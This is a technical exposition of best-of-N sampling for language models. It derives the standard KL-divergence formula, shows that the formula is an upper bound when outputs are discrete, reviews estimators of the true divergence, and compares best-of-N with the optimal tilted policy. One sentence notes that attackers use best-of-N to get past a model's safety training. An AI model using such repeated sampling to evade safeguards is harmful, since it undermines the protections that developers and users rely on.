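# The KL divergence and optimality of best-of-N sampling

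## Best-of-N sampling and the formula for its KL divergence

Best-of-N sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without further training. Given a prompt, the procedure draws N independent responses from the model, scores each with a second model, and returns the one with the highest score. For example, suppose the prompt asks for a summary of a forum post and N = 4. If the language model writes four summaries and the scoring model gives them 0.3, 1.1, −0.4 and 0.8, the user receives only the second.

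Best-of-N takes more computation than sampling once, since the model has to write N responses for every one that reaches the user. Sriraman and Block (2026) nevertheless call the method widely used in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. In a 2022 post for OpenAI, Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao reported that on WebGPT, a question-answering system that browses the web, best-of-64 beat a version trained with reinforcement learning, perhaps in part because 64 attempts could visit many more websites. Even best-of-4 gave human raters noticeably better answers. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) mention in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the developers of Llama 2 fine-tuned their model on responses selected this way, and that attackers use best-of-N to get past a model's safety training.

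The *reference model*, π_ref, is the language model that supplies the candidates, and π_ref(y) is the probability that it answers the prompt with the text y. The *reward model*, r, is the function that scores each response. It is usually a language model fitted to human judgements. For example, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, showed people pairs of summaries and trained a reward model to predict which one they would prefer. A *policy* is any probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The *best-of-N policy*, π_N, is the distribution of the winning candidate, which is random because the candidates are random. At N = 1 it is the reference model. As N grows, probability shifts from low-scoring responses to high-scoring ones.

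### Measuring how far a policy has moved

The standard measure of that shift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or *KL divergence*. It is the average, over responses y drawn from the new policy π, of the log of how much likelier π makes y than the reference model does:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E_{y∼π} [ log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

With natural logarithms, KL divergence is measured in nats. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose a policy samples from the reference model until it gets a response in some favoured set, and the reference model produces such a response one time in eight. The policy makes every response in the set eight times as likely as it was under the reference model, so the KL divergence is log 8, about 2.08 nats. The OpenAI post uses this kind of example to explain its interpretation of KL divergence as a measure of "how much optimization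 we have done".

According to Beirami and colleagues, a low KL divergence means that the new policy largely preserves the reference model's capabilities, including those that the reward model does not score. Stiennon and colleagues, who trained a summarising policy by reinforcement learning, subtracted a KL penalty from the reward to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single type of output and to keep its summaries close to those in the reward model's training data. Staying close to that data matters for what follows, because a learned score is only an estimate of quality, and there is little reason to trust it on text unlike the text it was fitted to.

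Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, warn against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods optimise. A policy can change in ways that increase the divergence without affecting the reward. A tiny, well-aimed change can also alter behaviour substantially while adding almost no divergence. In their experiments, reinforcement learning produced far more KL divergence than best-of-N did for comparable gains.

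Researchers plot expected reward on the vertical axis against KL divergence, because neither is enough to judge a method alone. Divergence is zero for a policy that is identical to the reference model, and reward can be maximized by a policy that puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, however far it diverges. Each setting of a method (each N, or each strength of the KL penalty) gives one point on that method's curve, and a higher curve means a better method. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, describe such curves as the common way to compare methods.

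Others put *win rate* on the vertical axis. This is the probability that a response from the policy scores above an independent response from the reference model, with a tie counting as half a win, so the reference model has a win rate of one half against itself. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) measure performance by win rate in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, and Sriraman and Block argue that it is often the more natural objective in practice. It suits best-of-N because both depend only on the order of the scores. Squaring every positive score, for example, would change the average reward but not which responses best-of-N returns or how often they win.

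With expected reward on the vertical axis, the best possible curve has a known form. *KL-constrained reinforcement learning* is the problem of finding the policy with the highest expected reward among all those whose KL divergence from the reference model is at most some limit Δ. Its solution, which Yang and colleagues prove to be unique, is the *tilted policy*

π_β(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(β·r(y)) / Z,

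where Z makes the probabilities add up to one and β ≥ 0 is set so that the divergence comes out at Δ. (Some papers write 1/β where this formula has β.) With β = 1, a response that scores one point above another gains on it by a factor of e, roughly 2.72. So the tilted policy depends on the size of the gaps between scores, whereas best-of-N depends only on their order, and there is no obvious reason why the two should end up anywhere near each other.

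### Deriving the formula

To place best-of-N on such a plot, we need its KL divergence. The definition involves π_N(y), the probability that best-of-N selects the text y, which depends on how y ranks among all the texts the reference model might have written. A change of variable lets us compute the divergence without knowing these ranks, at least in an idealised case where no two responses have the same score and each response has negligible probability.

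We can represent each response by its *reward quantile* u, the probability that a fresh response from the reference model scores no higher. A response with u = 0.9 scores at least as well as 90% of the reference model's responses. In the idealised case, the quantile of a random response from the reference model is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, because the chance of drawing a response from the bottom 30% is 30%, and likewise for any other percentage. Under the reference model, u therefore has density 1 everywhere on this interval, for any prompt and reward model.

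Best-of-N returns the response with the highest score, which is also the one with the highest quantile. The largest of N independent quantiles is below u only if all N of them are, and that has probability u^N. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's quantile:

N·u^(N−1)

Since the reference density is 1, this expression is also the factor by which best-of-N multiplies the likelihood of a response at quantile u. For N = 4 the factor is 4u³, so a response of median quality becomes half as likely and a response at the very top becomes four times as likely. The likelihood is unchanged at about u = 0.63.

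The KL divergence is the average of the log of this factor, taken over winners:

KL(π_N ‖ π_ref) = ∫₀¹ N·u^(N−1)·log( N·u^(N−1) ) du

The logarithm splits into log N + (N−1)·log u. The first part is constant and averages to itself. For the second part one needs the average of log u over winners, and integration by parts gives

∫₀¹ N·u^(N−1)·log u du = [ u^N·log u ]₀¹ − ∫₀¹ u^(N−1) du = 0 − 1/N.

Multiplying by N − 1 and adding log N yields the *standard formula*:

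KL(π_N ‖ π_ref) = log N − (N−1)/N

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, derives the same expression differently, by comparing one exponentially distributed random variable with the largest of N such variables.

The divergence is roughly log N because best-of-N approximately samples from the top 1/N of the distribution. A policy that sampled only from the top 1/N would make each response there N times likelier, so its divergence would be exactly log N. Best-of-N is less selective, because it returns a mediocre response when all N candidates are mediocre, and only the very best responses become N times likelier. Its divergence is therefore smaller than log N by (N−1)/N, which is close to one nat for large N.

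### Win rate, and what more samples buy

The win rate in the same idealised case needs no calculus. Draw N + 1 responses from the reference model, hand N of them to best-of-N and keep the last as the opponent. Best-of-N wins whenever the highest score of the whole batch is among its N. With no ties, each of the N + 1 responses is equally likely to have that score, so the win rate is

N/(N+1).

Beirami and colleagues give this argument as the intuition behind their own bound on the win rate. The density derived above confirms it. A response at quantile u beats a random response with probability u, and the average of u over the selected responses, ∫₀¹ u·N·u^(N−1) du, is again N/(N+1). This win rate is measured with the same reward model that selected the responses, so a win rate of 0.8 does not mean that people would prefer the selected response 80% of the time.

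| N | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.800 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.941 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.985 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.999 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.99998 |

The divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of samples. Once N is large, each doubling adds about 0.69 nats, whether it requires ten extra responses or ten thousand. The OpenAI post treats this as the main limitation of the method. It reports that on tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning could typically reach around 10 nats before true quality began to fall. Best-of-N would need about 60,000 samples per prompt to reach the same divergence. At N = 16 or N = 64, which are small enough for anyone to run, best-of-N stays within two or three nats of the reference model and already beats it in nearly every comparison scored by the reward model.

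### Where the formula came from, and what it assumes

The formula is appealing partly because it depends only on N, not on the prompt, the language model or the reward model. Researchers have to use samples to estimate the divergence for a policy trained by reinforcement learning, but for best-of-N they could calculate it directly from the formula.

Stiennon and colleagues gave the formula in an appendix to their 2020 paper on summarisation, and later work took it from that appendix. The 2022 OpenAI post presented it as exact, refining the naive guess of log N. Gao and colleagues cited the 2020 appendix and computed all their best-of-N divergences "analytically". They fitted curves of quality against the square root of KL divergence on data up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats by the formula, and then tested the fit with a run at N = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Those curves became a standard illustration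 of over-optimising an imperfect reward model, and their horizontal axis for best-of-N is computed from the formula. The comparison that found reinforcement learning to use more KL divergence than best-of-N also relies on the formula for its best-of-N values. Mroueh lists six works, including these three, that assumed the formula holds with equality.

The first step of the derivation assumes that the reward quantile of a fresh response is uniform, which holds only if no single score has positive probability under the reference model. This condition fails when different responses can tie, as they must when the reward is pass or fail. It also fails when the reference model gives any one response appreciable probability, because the N candidates may then include several copies of it, and choosing between copies has no effect. The OpenAI post does state that the distribution must have no point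 masses, meaning no single outcome with positive probability. Beirami and colleagues still regard as implicit in that derivation the requirement that responses be so improbable that the same one is unlikely to appear twice among the N. Mroueh gives a full list of sufficient conditions for equality: a reward that is different for every response, an infinite set of possible responses, and a distribution of rewards that is continuous and strictly increasing.

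Text does not meet these conditions, because a language model builds responses from a finite vocabulary and every response it can give has positive probability. For a prompt like "What is the capital of France?", a few short answers may account for most of the probability. On such a prompt, the formula overstates the divergence.

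## Why the formula is an upper bound, and how large the error can be

The standard formula already fails for a model with only two possible outputs. Beirami and colleagues, who first posted their paper in January 2024, consider two equally likely outputs, one of which the reward model prefers. Best-of-N returns the worse output only if all N candidates are the worse one, and that has probability 2^−N. Putting this into the definition of KL divergence gives

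KL(π_N ‖ π_ref) = log 2 − h(2^−N),

where h(x) = −x·log x − (1−x)·log(1−x) is the binary entropy, a measure of how uncertain a yes-or-no outcome is. Entropy is never negative, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.693 nats. The preferred output starts with probability one half and can at most double it. The formula, however, grows without limit.

| N | True KL divergence (nats) | Standard formula (nats) |
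|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.69 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 0.69 | 3.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 5.91 |

By N = 16, the samples almost certainly include the preferred output, and drawing more only adds duplicates.

### The exact distribution

The general case works the same way. Suppose that there are finitely many possible responses and that no two have the same score. Let F(y) be the reward quantile of y, and let F⁻(y) be the probability that a fresh response from the reference model scores strictly lower than y. The difference between the two is π_ref(y). All N candidates score no higher than y with probability F(y)^N, and all of them score strictly lower with probability F⁻(y)^N. Best-of-N returns y when the first of these events happens without the second, so

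π_N(y) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N.

For the preferred output in the example above, F = 1 and F⁻ = 1/2, which gives 1 − 2^−N as it should.

This expression limits how much likelier best-of-N can make any response. For any two numbers a and b,

b^N − a^N = (b − a)·(b^(N−1) + b^(N−2)·a + … + a^(N−1)).

With b = F(y) and a = F⁻(y), the first bracket is π_ref(y), and the second has N terms, none larger than 1. Therefore π_N(y) is at most N·π_ref(y). The KL divergence is an average of log(π_N(y)/π_ref(y)), so it is at most log N.

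Sriraman and Block derive the same limit on the ratio differently. Picking a candidate uniformly at random from a batch of N is equivalent to sampling once from the reference model. If y is in the batch, the random pick returns it with probability at least 1/N, and best-of-N returns it with probability at most 1. So any response is at most N times as likely under best-of-N as under the reference model, however ties are broken.

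### From log N to the standard formula

We can remove the remaining (N−1)/N by dividing the interval from 0 to 1 into one piece per response, ordered from worst to best, with each piece as long as its response's probability. Sampling from the reference model is then equivalent to picking a uniform random point and returning the response whose piece contains it. Sampling from best-of-N is equivalent to picking N such points and returning the response whose piece contains the largest. Both policies therefore apply the same function from points to responses, and differ only in the distribution of the point. The standard formula is exactly the KL divergence between those two distributions.

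The *data-processing inequality* is a general theorem that applying the same function to two random quantities cannot increase the KL divergence between them. A function can merge outcomes but cannot split them. Someone who sees only the response has less evidence about which policy produced it than someone who sees the exact point. The divergence between responses is therefore at most the divergence between points:

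KL(π_N ‖ π_ref) ≤ log N − (N−1)/N.

For example, with two equally likely outputs and N = 4, the likelihood factor 4u³ rises from 0.5 to 4 across the upper half of the interval. All points in that half give the same output, whose actual likelihood factor is 1.875. The formula counts the variation in 4u³ across this half as divergence, although the output distribution has no such variation.

Beirami and colleagues prove the inequality directly, one piece at a time, and their calculation also gives the exact error:

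log N − (N−1)/N − KL(π_N ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π_N(y)·L(y).

Here L(y) is the KL divergence between the distribution of the winning point, given that it falls in y's piece, and the uniform distribution on that piece. It is never negative, and it is small when the piece is so short that N·u^(N−1) hardly changes along it.

The argument still holds when scores tie. Responses with the same score share one piece of the interval from 0 to 1, and the piece's length is the total probability of that score. Sriraman and Block place each candidate at an independent random position within its piece, and prove that the resulting point is uniform between 0 and 1 under the reference model. Taking the candidate with the highest point is then the same as best-of-N with random tie-breaking. The point determines the score, and the response is a random draw from the reference model's responses with that score, whichever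 policy produced the point. The data-processing inequality also holds for random functions like this one. Keeping the earliest of the tied candidates has the same effect as breaking ties at random, because the candidates' order is unrelated to their content. A fixed rule, such as alphabetical order, turns the scores into a strict ranking, so the original proof applies.

### Continuous outputs, and when equality holds

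Beirami and colleagues proved the bound for finitely many responses with distinct scores. Mroueh dropped both restrictions, which extends the bound to models with continuous outputs, such as the diffusion models that generate images. That proof starts from exponential random variables instead of uniform ones. An exponential variable E is a positive random number that exceeds t with probability e^−t, so 1 − e^−E is uniform between 0 and 1. Reading off the score at that quantile turns E into a random score from the reference model. Call the combined function T. Since T never decreases, it preserves order, and the largest of N scores has the same distribution as T applied to the largest of N exponentials. (Statisticians call this the Rényi representation.)

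The KL divergence between the largest of N exponentials and a single one is again log N − (N−1)/N. Mroueh then applies the data-processing inequality twice, first to go from exponentials to scores and then to go from scores back to responses.

Equality holds when neither step discards information. The step from scores to responses never does, because the response determines the score. The step from exponentials to scores discards information exactly when some score has positive probability, because T then maps a whole range of exponentials to that score. Equality therefore holds whenever the distribution of scores is continuous, and Mroueh's further condition that every response have its own score is unnecessary. The distribution of scores over text responses is never continuous, so for N > 1 the formula is always at least slightly too high.

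The same method bounds other measures of how far best-of-N moves the distribution. Mroueh bounds the *total variation distance*, the largest change in the probability of any event. At N = 4 it is at most 0.47. The *χ² divergence* averages the squared relative change in probability, so it gives large increases much more weight. It is at most (N−1)²/(2N−1), or roughly N/2.

### How large the error is

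Beirami and colleagues prove that the error is at most

2N(N−1)·Σ_y π_ref(y)².

The sum is the probability that two independent responses are identical. N candidates form N(N−1)/2 pairs, so the whole expression is four times the expected number of identical pairs among them. If no response has probability above δ, the sum is at most δ and the error is at most 2N(N−1)δ. For δ = 10^−9 and N = 1,000, the error is at most about 0.002 nats, and the formula gives 5.91 nats.

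This limit is often far larger than the actual error. With 10,000 equally likely responses and N = 1,000, the limit is about 200 nats, but the actual error is about 0.0004. The candidates then include around 50 identical pairs, but nearly all are pairs of losing responses, which do not affect the outcome. The formula becomes inaccurate when the winner is likely to appear more than once, so in practice N·δ has to be small, even if N²·δ is not.

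In the other direction, let ε be the probability of the top-scoring response. The KL divergence of best-of-N never exceeds log(1/ε), because no response becomes more than 1/ε times likelier. For the top response, this holds because its probability cannot exceed 1. Any other response has F(y) ≤ 1 − ε, so by the factorisation above it becomes at most N·(1−ε)^(N−1) times likelier. This factor is also at most 1/ε, because N·ε·(1−ε)^(N−1) is the probability that exactly one candidate is the top response. The formula keeps growing with N beyond log(1/ε), and its error is at least log(N·ε) − (N−1)/N. Beirami and colleagues also find that the error grows like log(N·ε) once N·ε is large.

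For long open-ended answers with finely graded scores, the formula is accurate. A 200-token answer in which every token had probability 0.8 has a total probability of about 4 × 10^−20, so it won't appear twice in any practical number of samples. For short factual answers, the formula can be too high. Suppose the top-scoring answer to "What is the capital of France?" has probability 0.3. The divergence then cannot exceed 1.20 nats for any N, but the formula passes that value at N = 8 and gives 1.84 at N = 16.

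The formula can overestimate the divergence even when responses are long, because tied scores matter as much as repeated text. Under random tie-breaking, all responses with the same score gain or lose probability by the same factor, so they behave like a single response with their combined probability. If a model writes long computer programs that never repeat, and one in ten passes a test, the divergence cannot exceed log 10, or 2.30 nats. At N = 64 it is 2.29 nats, while the formula gives 3.17. The formula also overestimates the divergence for a grader that gives whole marks from 1 to 10, once most batches contain a 10.

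In such cases one can estimate the divergence from the scores, since it depends only on their distribution. In *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) use a pilot set of scored items to convert best-of-N into a KL divergence.

### Estimating the divergence from the selected response

When scores are distinct, the error depends largely on how probable the selected response was under the reference model. Anyone with access to the model's token probabilities can compute that number. Beirami and colleagues call it ε_N and use it to estimate the divergence. Their simpler estimator is

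log( (1 − (1−ε_N)^N) / ε_N ).

Its average is provably at least the true divergence, because a response of a given probability gains most if it has the top score, and the estimator treats every selected response as if it did. For very improbable responses, however, it comes out at about log N, nearly one nat too high. Their main estimator corrects this:

d_N(ε) = (1−ε)^N · [ log N + (N−1)·log(1−ε) − (N−1)/N ] + (1 − (1−ε)^N) · log( (1 − (1−ε)^N) / ε ).

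The estimator treats the selected response as the top one and everything below it as continuous. It agrees with the standard formula when N·ε is tiny and approaches log(1/ε) when N·ε is large. It always lies between zero and the standard formula. In the two-output example at N = 4, the estimator gives 0.50 nats, the standard formula gives 0.64, and the true value is 0.46.

Beirami and colleagues first tested the estimator on uniform distributions over 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 outputs. The true divergence levelled off once N reached about the number of outputs, and the estimator followed it closely. They also constructed two harder cases. The first has five outputs, where the best has probability 10^−4 and the other four share the rest equally. At N = 100 the true divergence is about 1.4 nats and the formula gives 3.6, even though N·ε is only 0.01 for the top output. The formula is too high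 because the second-best output, which has probability 0.25, wins nearly every time. The second case has 200 outputs, and the best three have probabilities 10^−5, 10^−3 and 10^−1. The divergence rises in steps as N becomes large enough for each of these three to appear among the samples. In both cases, the average of the estimator tracked the true value.

Beirami and colleagues tested the formula and the estimator on real text by sampling from Gemma 9B IT, an instruction-following model from Google. They used four prompts from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions. One prompt asked for the capital of France, and another asked for three tips for staying healthy. The reward was the log-probability of the response under the reference model. On the two prompts with the least varied answers, the formula was loose even at N ≈ 20, and the estimator was much more accurate. Rewarding short responses instead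 gave similar results. These tests show that the formula can be loose for a real model, but not how often this happens. Beirami and colleagues describe the four prompts as "cherry picked", and rewarding probable text gives the most probable response the highest reward, which tends to enlarge the error.

The estimator's main weakness is its variance. In the five-output case at N = 1,000, best-of-N finds the rare best output about one time in ten. The estimate is 5.91 nats when it does and 1.39 nats when it doesn't. The average of 1.82 matches the true divergence, but reducing the standard error to 0.1 nats takes about 180 repetitions of best-of-1,000. The standard error of an average falls with the square root of the number of repetitions, so Beirami and colleagues are too optimistic in suggesting that this number need grow only with the logarithm of the desired precision.

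They also conjectured that the average of d_N(ε_N) is never below the true divergence. They supported this with tens of thousands of random numerical experiments but had no proof, and the 2025 conference version still lists it as a conjecture. The conjecture follows from the exact expression for the error, in which L(y) measures how unevenly the winning point falls within y's piece.

Let s be the position within that piece after it is rescaled to length 1. The winning point has a density proportional to (c + s)^(N−1), where c = F⁻(y)/π_ref(y). A larger c makes this density flatter and L(y) smaller. To see this, take c′ < c. The ratio of the density with c′ to the density with c increases with s, so reducing c to c′ shifts weight towards the end where the density is already high, which takes it further from uniform. For a given π_ref(y), c is largest when the piece is at the top of the interval,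 so L(y) is at least L_top(y), its value there.

The estimator equals the standard formula minus L_top(y)·(1 − (1−ε_N)^N). Because the last factor is at most 1, the estimator never subtracts more than L(y), so its average cannot fall below the true divergence. Removing that factor would give a tighter estimator that still errs on the high side. In the two-output example at N = 4, this lowers the result from 0.50 to 0.49.

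### What this means for published plots

Theorists now cite the formula as an upper bound. For example, *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses it to bound one term when comparing best-of-N with the tilted policy. Beirami and colleagues say that published plots treating it as an equality, including those of Gao and colleagues, are conservative. The measured reward at each N is unaffected, but best-of-N achieves it at a lower divergence than the plots show, so each point belongs further to the left.

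Gao and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning uses more KL divergence than best-of-N still holds, because correcting the formula's error can only widen the difference. A claim that some other method beats best-of-N at equal divergence is less secure, particularly on tasks with short answers or pass/fail scores, where the plotted best-of-N curve may lie well below the true one.

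## How close best-of-N comes to the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence

No policy has a higher expected reward than the tilted policy at the same KL divergence, so the tilted policy is the standard to measure best-of-N against. Yang and colleagues prove a lemma that makes the comparison easy. By definition, log(π_β(y)/π_ref(y)) = β·r(y) − log Z. Averaging this over any policy π, and then over π_β itself, gives

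KL(π ‖ π_β) = [ KL(π ‖ π_ref) − KL(π_β ‖ π_ref) ] + β·[ E_{π_β} r − E_π r ].

The first bracket is how much more divergence π uses than the tilted policy, and the second is how much less expected reward it gets. If the two policies have the same expected reward, the extra divergence equals the KL divergence of π from the tilted policy. A nearly optimal policy must therefore be close to the tilted policy.

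### Win rate against divergence

When no scores tie, the win rate of a policy is the average reward quantile u of its responses. Maximising win rate under a KL limit is therefore KL-constrained reinforcement learning with u as the reward. Gui and colleagues solve this problem. The optimal policy multiplies the likelihood of a response at quantile u by β·e^(βu)/(e^β − 1), and it has

win rate W = 1/(1 − e^(−β)) − 1/β,  KL divergence = β·W − log((e^β − 1)/β).

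Best-of-4 has a win rate of 0.8 at a KL divergence of 0.636 nats. The tilted policy reaches the same win rate at β ≈ 4.80, with a KL divergence of 0.617 nats. The two policies differ mainly at the extremes of reward. Compared with the reference policy, the tilted policy multiplies the likelihood of a response at the very top by 4.84, and best-of-4 multiplies it by 4. At the very bottom, the factors are 0.04 for the tilted policy and zero for best-of-4.

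Beirami and colleagues analyse a simple selection rule that does less well than best-of-N. The rule, called rewind-and-repeat, draws responses until one reaches a fixed score. If a fraction w of the reference model's responses qualify, the KL divergence is log(1/w) and the win rate is 1 − w/2. A win rate of 0.8 requires w = 0.4, which gives a divergence of log 2.5 = 0.916 nats.

| N | Win rate | Best-of-N (nats) | Tilted policy (nats) | Score threshold (nats) |
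|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.1931 | 0.1726 | 0.4055 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.6363 | 0.6169 | 0.9163 |
| 16 | 0.941 | 1.8351 | 1.8332 | 2.1401 |
| 64 | 0.985 | 3.1745 | 3.1744 | 3.4812 |

Best-of-N's KL divergence is at most 0.023 nats above the minimum needed for the same win rate. This maximum occurs at N = 3, and for large N the excess is about 1/(2N²). At equal KL divergence, the optimal tilted policy's win rate is always less than one percentage point higher than best-of-N's. The threshold rule's excess is larger, approaching about 0.31 nats as the win rate approaches 1.

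The threshold rule needs fewer draws, however. It takes 1/w draws on average, which is 2.5 for a win rate of 0.8, while best-of-N takes four. For large N, it takes about half as many draws as best-of-N for the same win rate. Beirami and colleagues conclude that the threshold rule raises the reward more effectively for a given amount of computation, but they leave open how best to balance computation, reward and divergence.

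Gui and colleagues also checked whether best-of-N preserves other features of the text, which is the purpose of limiting the divergence. They measured the average length of responses on dialogues from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Best-of-8 had a high win rate and changed the length very little. Models trained with other alignment methods changed it more at comparable win rates.

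### Win rate with discrete outputs

Ties and repeated responses lower the win rate as well as the divergence. Beirami and colleagues prove that the win rate of best-of-N is at most N/(N+1) for discrete outputs. The bound follows from placing each response at a random point within its piece of the interval from 0 to 1, as in the proof of the KL bound. The highest of N points is higher than an independent opponent's point with probability exactly N/(N+1). When both points fall in the same piece, the selected point is the higher one more than half the time, but such a tie counts as only half a win.

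The shortfall in win rate is at most (N−1)/2 times the probability that two independent responses are identical. For large N, it approaches half the probability of the highest-reward response. If the best answer to a factual question has probability 0.3, no policy can have a win rate above 0.85.

Since both quantities fall, it is not obvious whether discrete outputs make the trade-off better or worse. Eliminating N from the two tie-free formulas gives the curve

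KL = log( W/(1−W) ) + 1/W − 2,

and Beirami and colleagues conjecture that best-of-N never does better than this curve. The conjecture is false. Suppose that a reference model gives one bad response with probability 0.3 and spreads the remaining 0.7 evenly over a million better responses with distinct scores. Best-of-2 returns the bad response with probability 0.09. Its win rate is 0.6622 and its divergence is 0.1758 nats, but the curve requires 0.1832 nats for that win rate.

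The tie-free best-of-2 policy makes the very worst responses almost impossible, which increases the divergence but adds little to the win rate. Merging those responses into one avoids some of that increase. The improvement can only be slight, because the tilted policy's curve is also an upper bound for discrete outputs. The bound still applies because spreading each response's probability evenly over its piece turns any discrete policy into a continuous one with the same divergence and win rate.

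### When best-of-N is exactly optimal

Best-of-N multiplies the likelihood at quantile u by N·u^(N−1) = N·exp((N−1)·log u). This makes it a tilted policy with reward log u and β = N − 1, so it achieves the highest average log u possible at its KL divergence. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2025) derive this result in *BOND* and use it to train a model that imitates best-of-N with a single sample. For discrete outputs, they add a correction between 0 and (log N)/(N−1) to log u.

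The logarithm penalises bad responses heavily. Moving from the 1st percentile to the 2nd adds as much to log u as moving from the median to the top. Best-of-N therefore suppresses the worst responses more than a policy that maximises win rate does.

For the original reward r, the match is exact when r is a linear function of log u. In *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove that no other tie-free reward will do. For N ≥ 2, best-of-N equals the tilted policy if and only if the cumulative distribution of scores under the reference model is a shifted exponential,

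P(r ≤ l) = exp( β(l − b)/(N−1) ) for l ≤ b.

In other words, there is a maximum score b, and how far a response falls below b is exponentially distributed. If that distribution has rate λ, best-of-N matches the tilted policy with β = λ(N−1), so it lies on the optimal curve at every N.

Rounding such a reward to a finite vocabulary does little harm. Balasundaram and Rameshwar take d equally likely outputs and give the i-th one the reward b + ((N−1)/β)·log(i/d). For N ≥ 4, the KL divergence of best-of-N from the tilted policy is then

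N / (8(N−2)d²)

to leading order in 1/d. With N = 10 and d = 1,000 that is about 1.6 × 10^−7 nats. They also say that an exact match is possible only for continuous outputs, which is too strong. If there are just two possible outputs, every policy that favours the better one is a tilted policy, so best-of-N is always exactly optimal.

### When the size of the reward matters

Best-of-N can do noticeably worse on expected reward than on win rate. Suppose the scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1. Tilting by β then raises the average score by β and produces a KL divergence of β²/2 nats, so the largest possible gain at divergence D is √(2D).

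If scores are normally distributed, the best of four is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean. The tilted policy gains 1.13 standard deviations at the same KL divergence of 0.636 nats. For N = 1,000, the gains are 3.24 and 3.44. Best-of-N achieves 91% of the possible gain at N = 4 and 94% at N = 1,000.

The distance between the two policies nevertheless grows with N. By the identity at the start of this section, best-of-N is 0.11 nats from the tilted policy of equal divergence at N = 4, and 0.67 nats at N = 1,000. Tilting moves the bell curve to higher scores without changing its width, but the distribution of the best score gets narrower as N grows. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) approximates best-of-N as a tilted policy with β about √(2·log N)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. This approximation rests on what the paper calls strong assumptions, and even for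 normal scores it does not capture this narrowing.

Uneven gaps between rewards can cause larger losses. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) includes an example with three outputs, which have probabilities 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05 and rewards 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. The middle output is hardly better than the worst one, but best-of-4 raises its probability from 0.2 to 0.50 because it outranks the worst. The top output rises only to 0.19. Best-of-4 has an average reward of 0.24 at a KL divergence of 0.42 nats. The tilted policy reaches an average reward of 0.32 at the same divergence, because it keeps the middle output at about 0.19 and raises the top one to 0.34. In the paper's plot, best-of-N stays visibly below the optimal curve until N is about 50.

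The remedy proposed there is to draw N candidates and choose one at random, with probability proportional to exp(β·r). For rewards between 0 and 1, the KL divergence of the tilted policy from this "soft" best-of-N is at most sinh²(β/2)/N. The method still needs enough candidates, because any procedure that must return one of its samples needs at least nine of them here to return the top output 34% of the time.

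### Long responses

Yang and colleagues show that best-of-N approaches the tilted policy as responses get longer. They assume that a response consists of m tokens drawn independently from the same distribution p, and that its reward is the sum of a fixed score for each token. They let the number of samples grow exponentially with length, N = exp(mδ), and compare best-of-N with the tilted policy whose KL divergence is mδ. That policy also draws its tokens independently, but from a tilted version of p called φ_δ.

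Best-of-N selects whole responses, so it does not draw tokens independently. The proof therefore uses token frequencies, the fraction of a response that each token makes up. By Sanov's theorem, a random response has frequencies close to λ with probability roughly exp(−m·KL(λ ‖ p)).

Among exp(mδ) candidates, frequencies with KL(λ ‖ p) below δ almost certainly appear, and those with KL(λ ‖ p) above δ almost certainly do not. Best-of-N returns a candidate with the highest reward among those that appear. The frequencies with the highest reward subject to KL(λ ‖ p) ≤ δ are φ_δ, the solution to the KL-constrained problem for a single token, so the winner's frequencies converge to φ_δ. The number of possible frequency vectors grows only polynomially with m, so the exponentially small probabilities that the winner has frequencies away from φ_δ still add up to almost nothing.

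(The written proof contains one false bound. For a candidate too good to be expected among N samples, it has the probability that no rival scores higher going to zero, when in fact it goes to one. The conclusion survives because such candidates are too rare to appear.)

Since reward is additive, equal frequencies mean equal reward per token in the limit. The identity from the start of this section completes the argument. The divergence of best-of-N from the reference model is at most log N = mδ, so the first bracket is not positive. The second bracket, divided by m, goes to zero. Hence

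(1/m)·KL(π_N ‖ π_β) → 0.

Yang and colleagues illustrate the result with three tokens of probability 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, δ = 0.11 and m = 10, which makes N about 3. They describe the average frequencies under best-of-3 as "remarkably close" to φ_δ, but the match is weaker than that for the first token, which has the highest score. The tilted policy φ_δ raises that token's share from 20% to 39%, while best-of-3 raises it only to about 29%, according to a normal approximation. The comparison allows the tilted policy a KL divergence of 1.1 nats, but that of best-of-3 cannot exceed 0.43. This difference matters a great deal at N = 3 and becomes negligible only when log N is large.

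They also report that in experiments with random p and random rewards, best-of-N was always within 0.01 nats of the tilted policy for N up to 1,000 when there were more than 1,000 possible outputs. With fewer than ten outputs, it was within 0.5 nats. The 0.01-nat limit cannot hold for rewards in general, because the gap is 0.67 nats at N = 1,000 when rewards are normally distributed.

The way they generated the rewards may explain it. Their reward is the log of a probability under a second random distribution q, and they do not say how they drew q. If they drew uniform random numbers and divided by their sum, as is common, the reward would be the log of a uniform variable plus a constant. This is exactly the shifted exponential for which best-of-N is optimal.

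### Tokens that depend on earlier tokens

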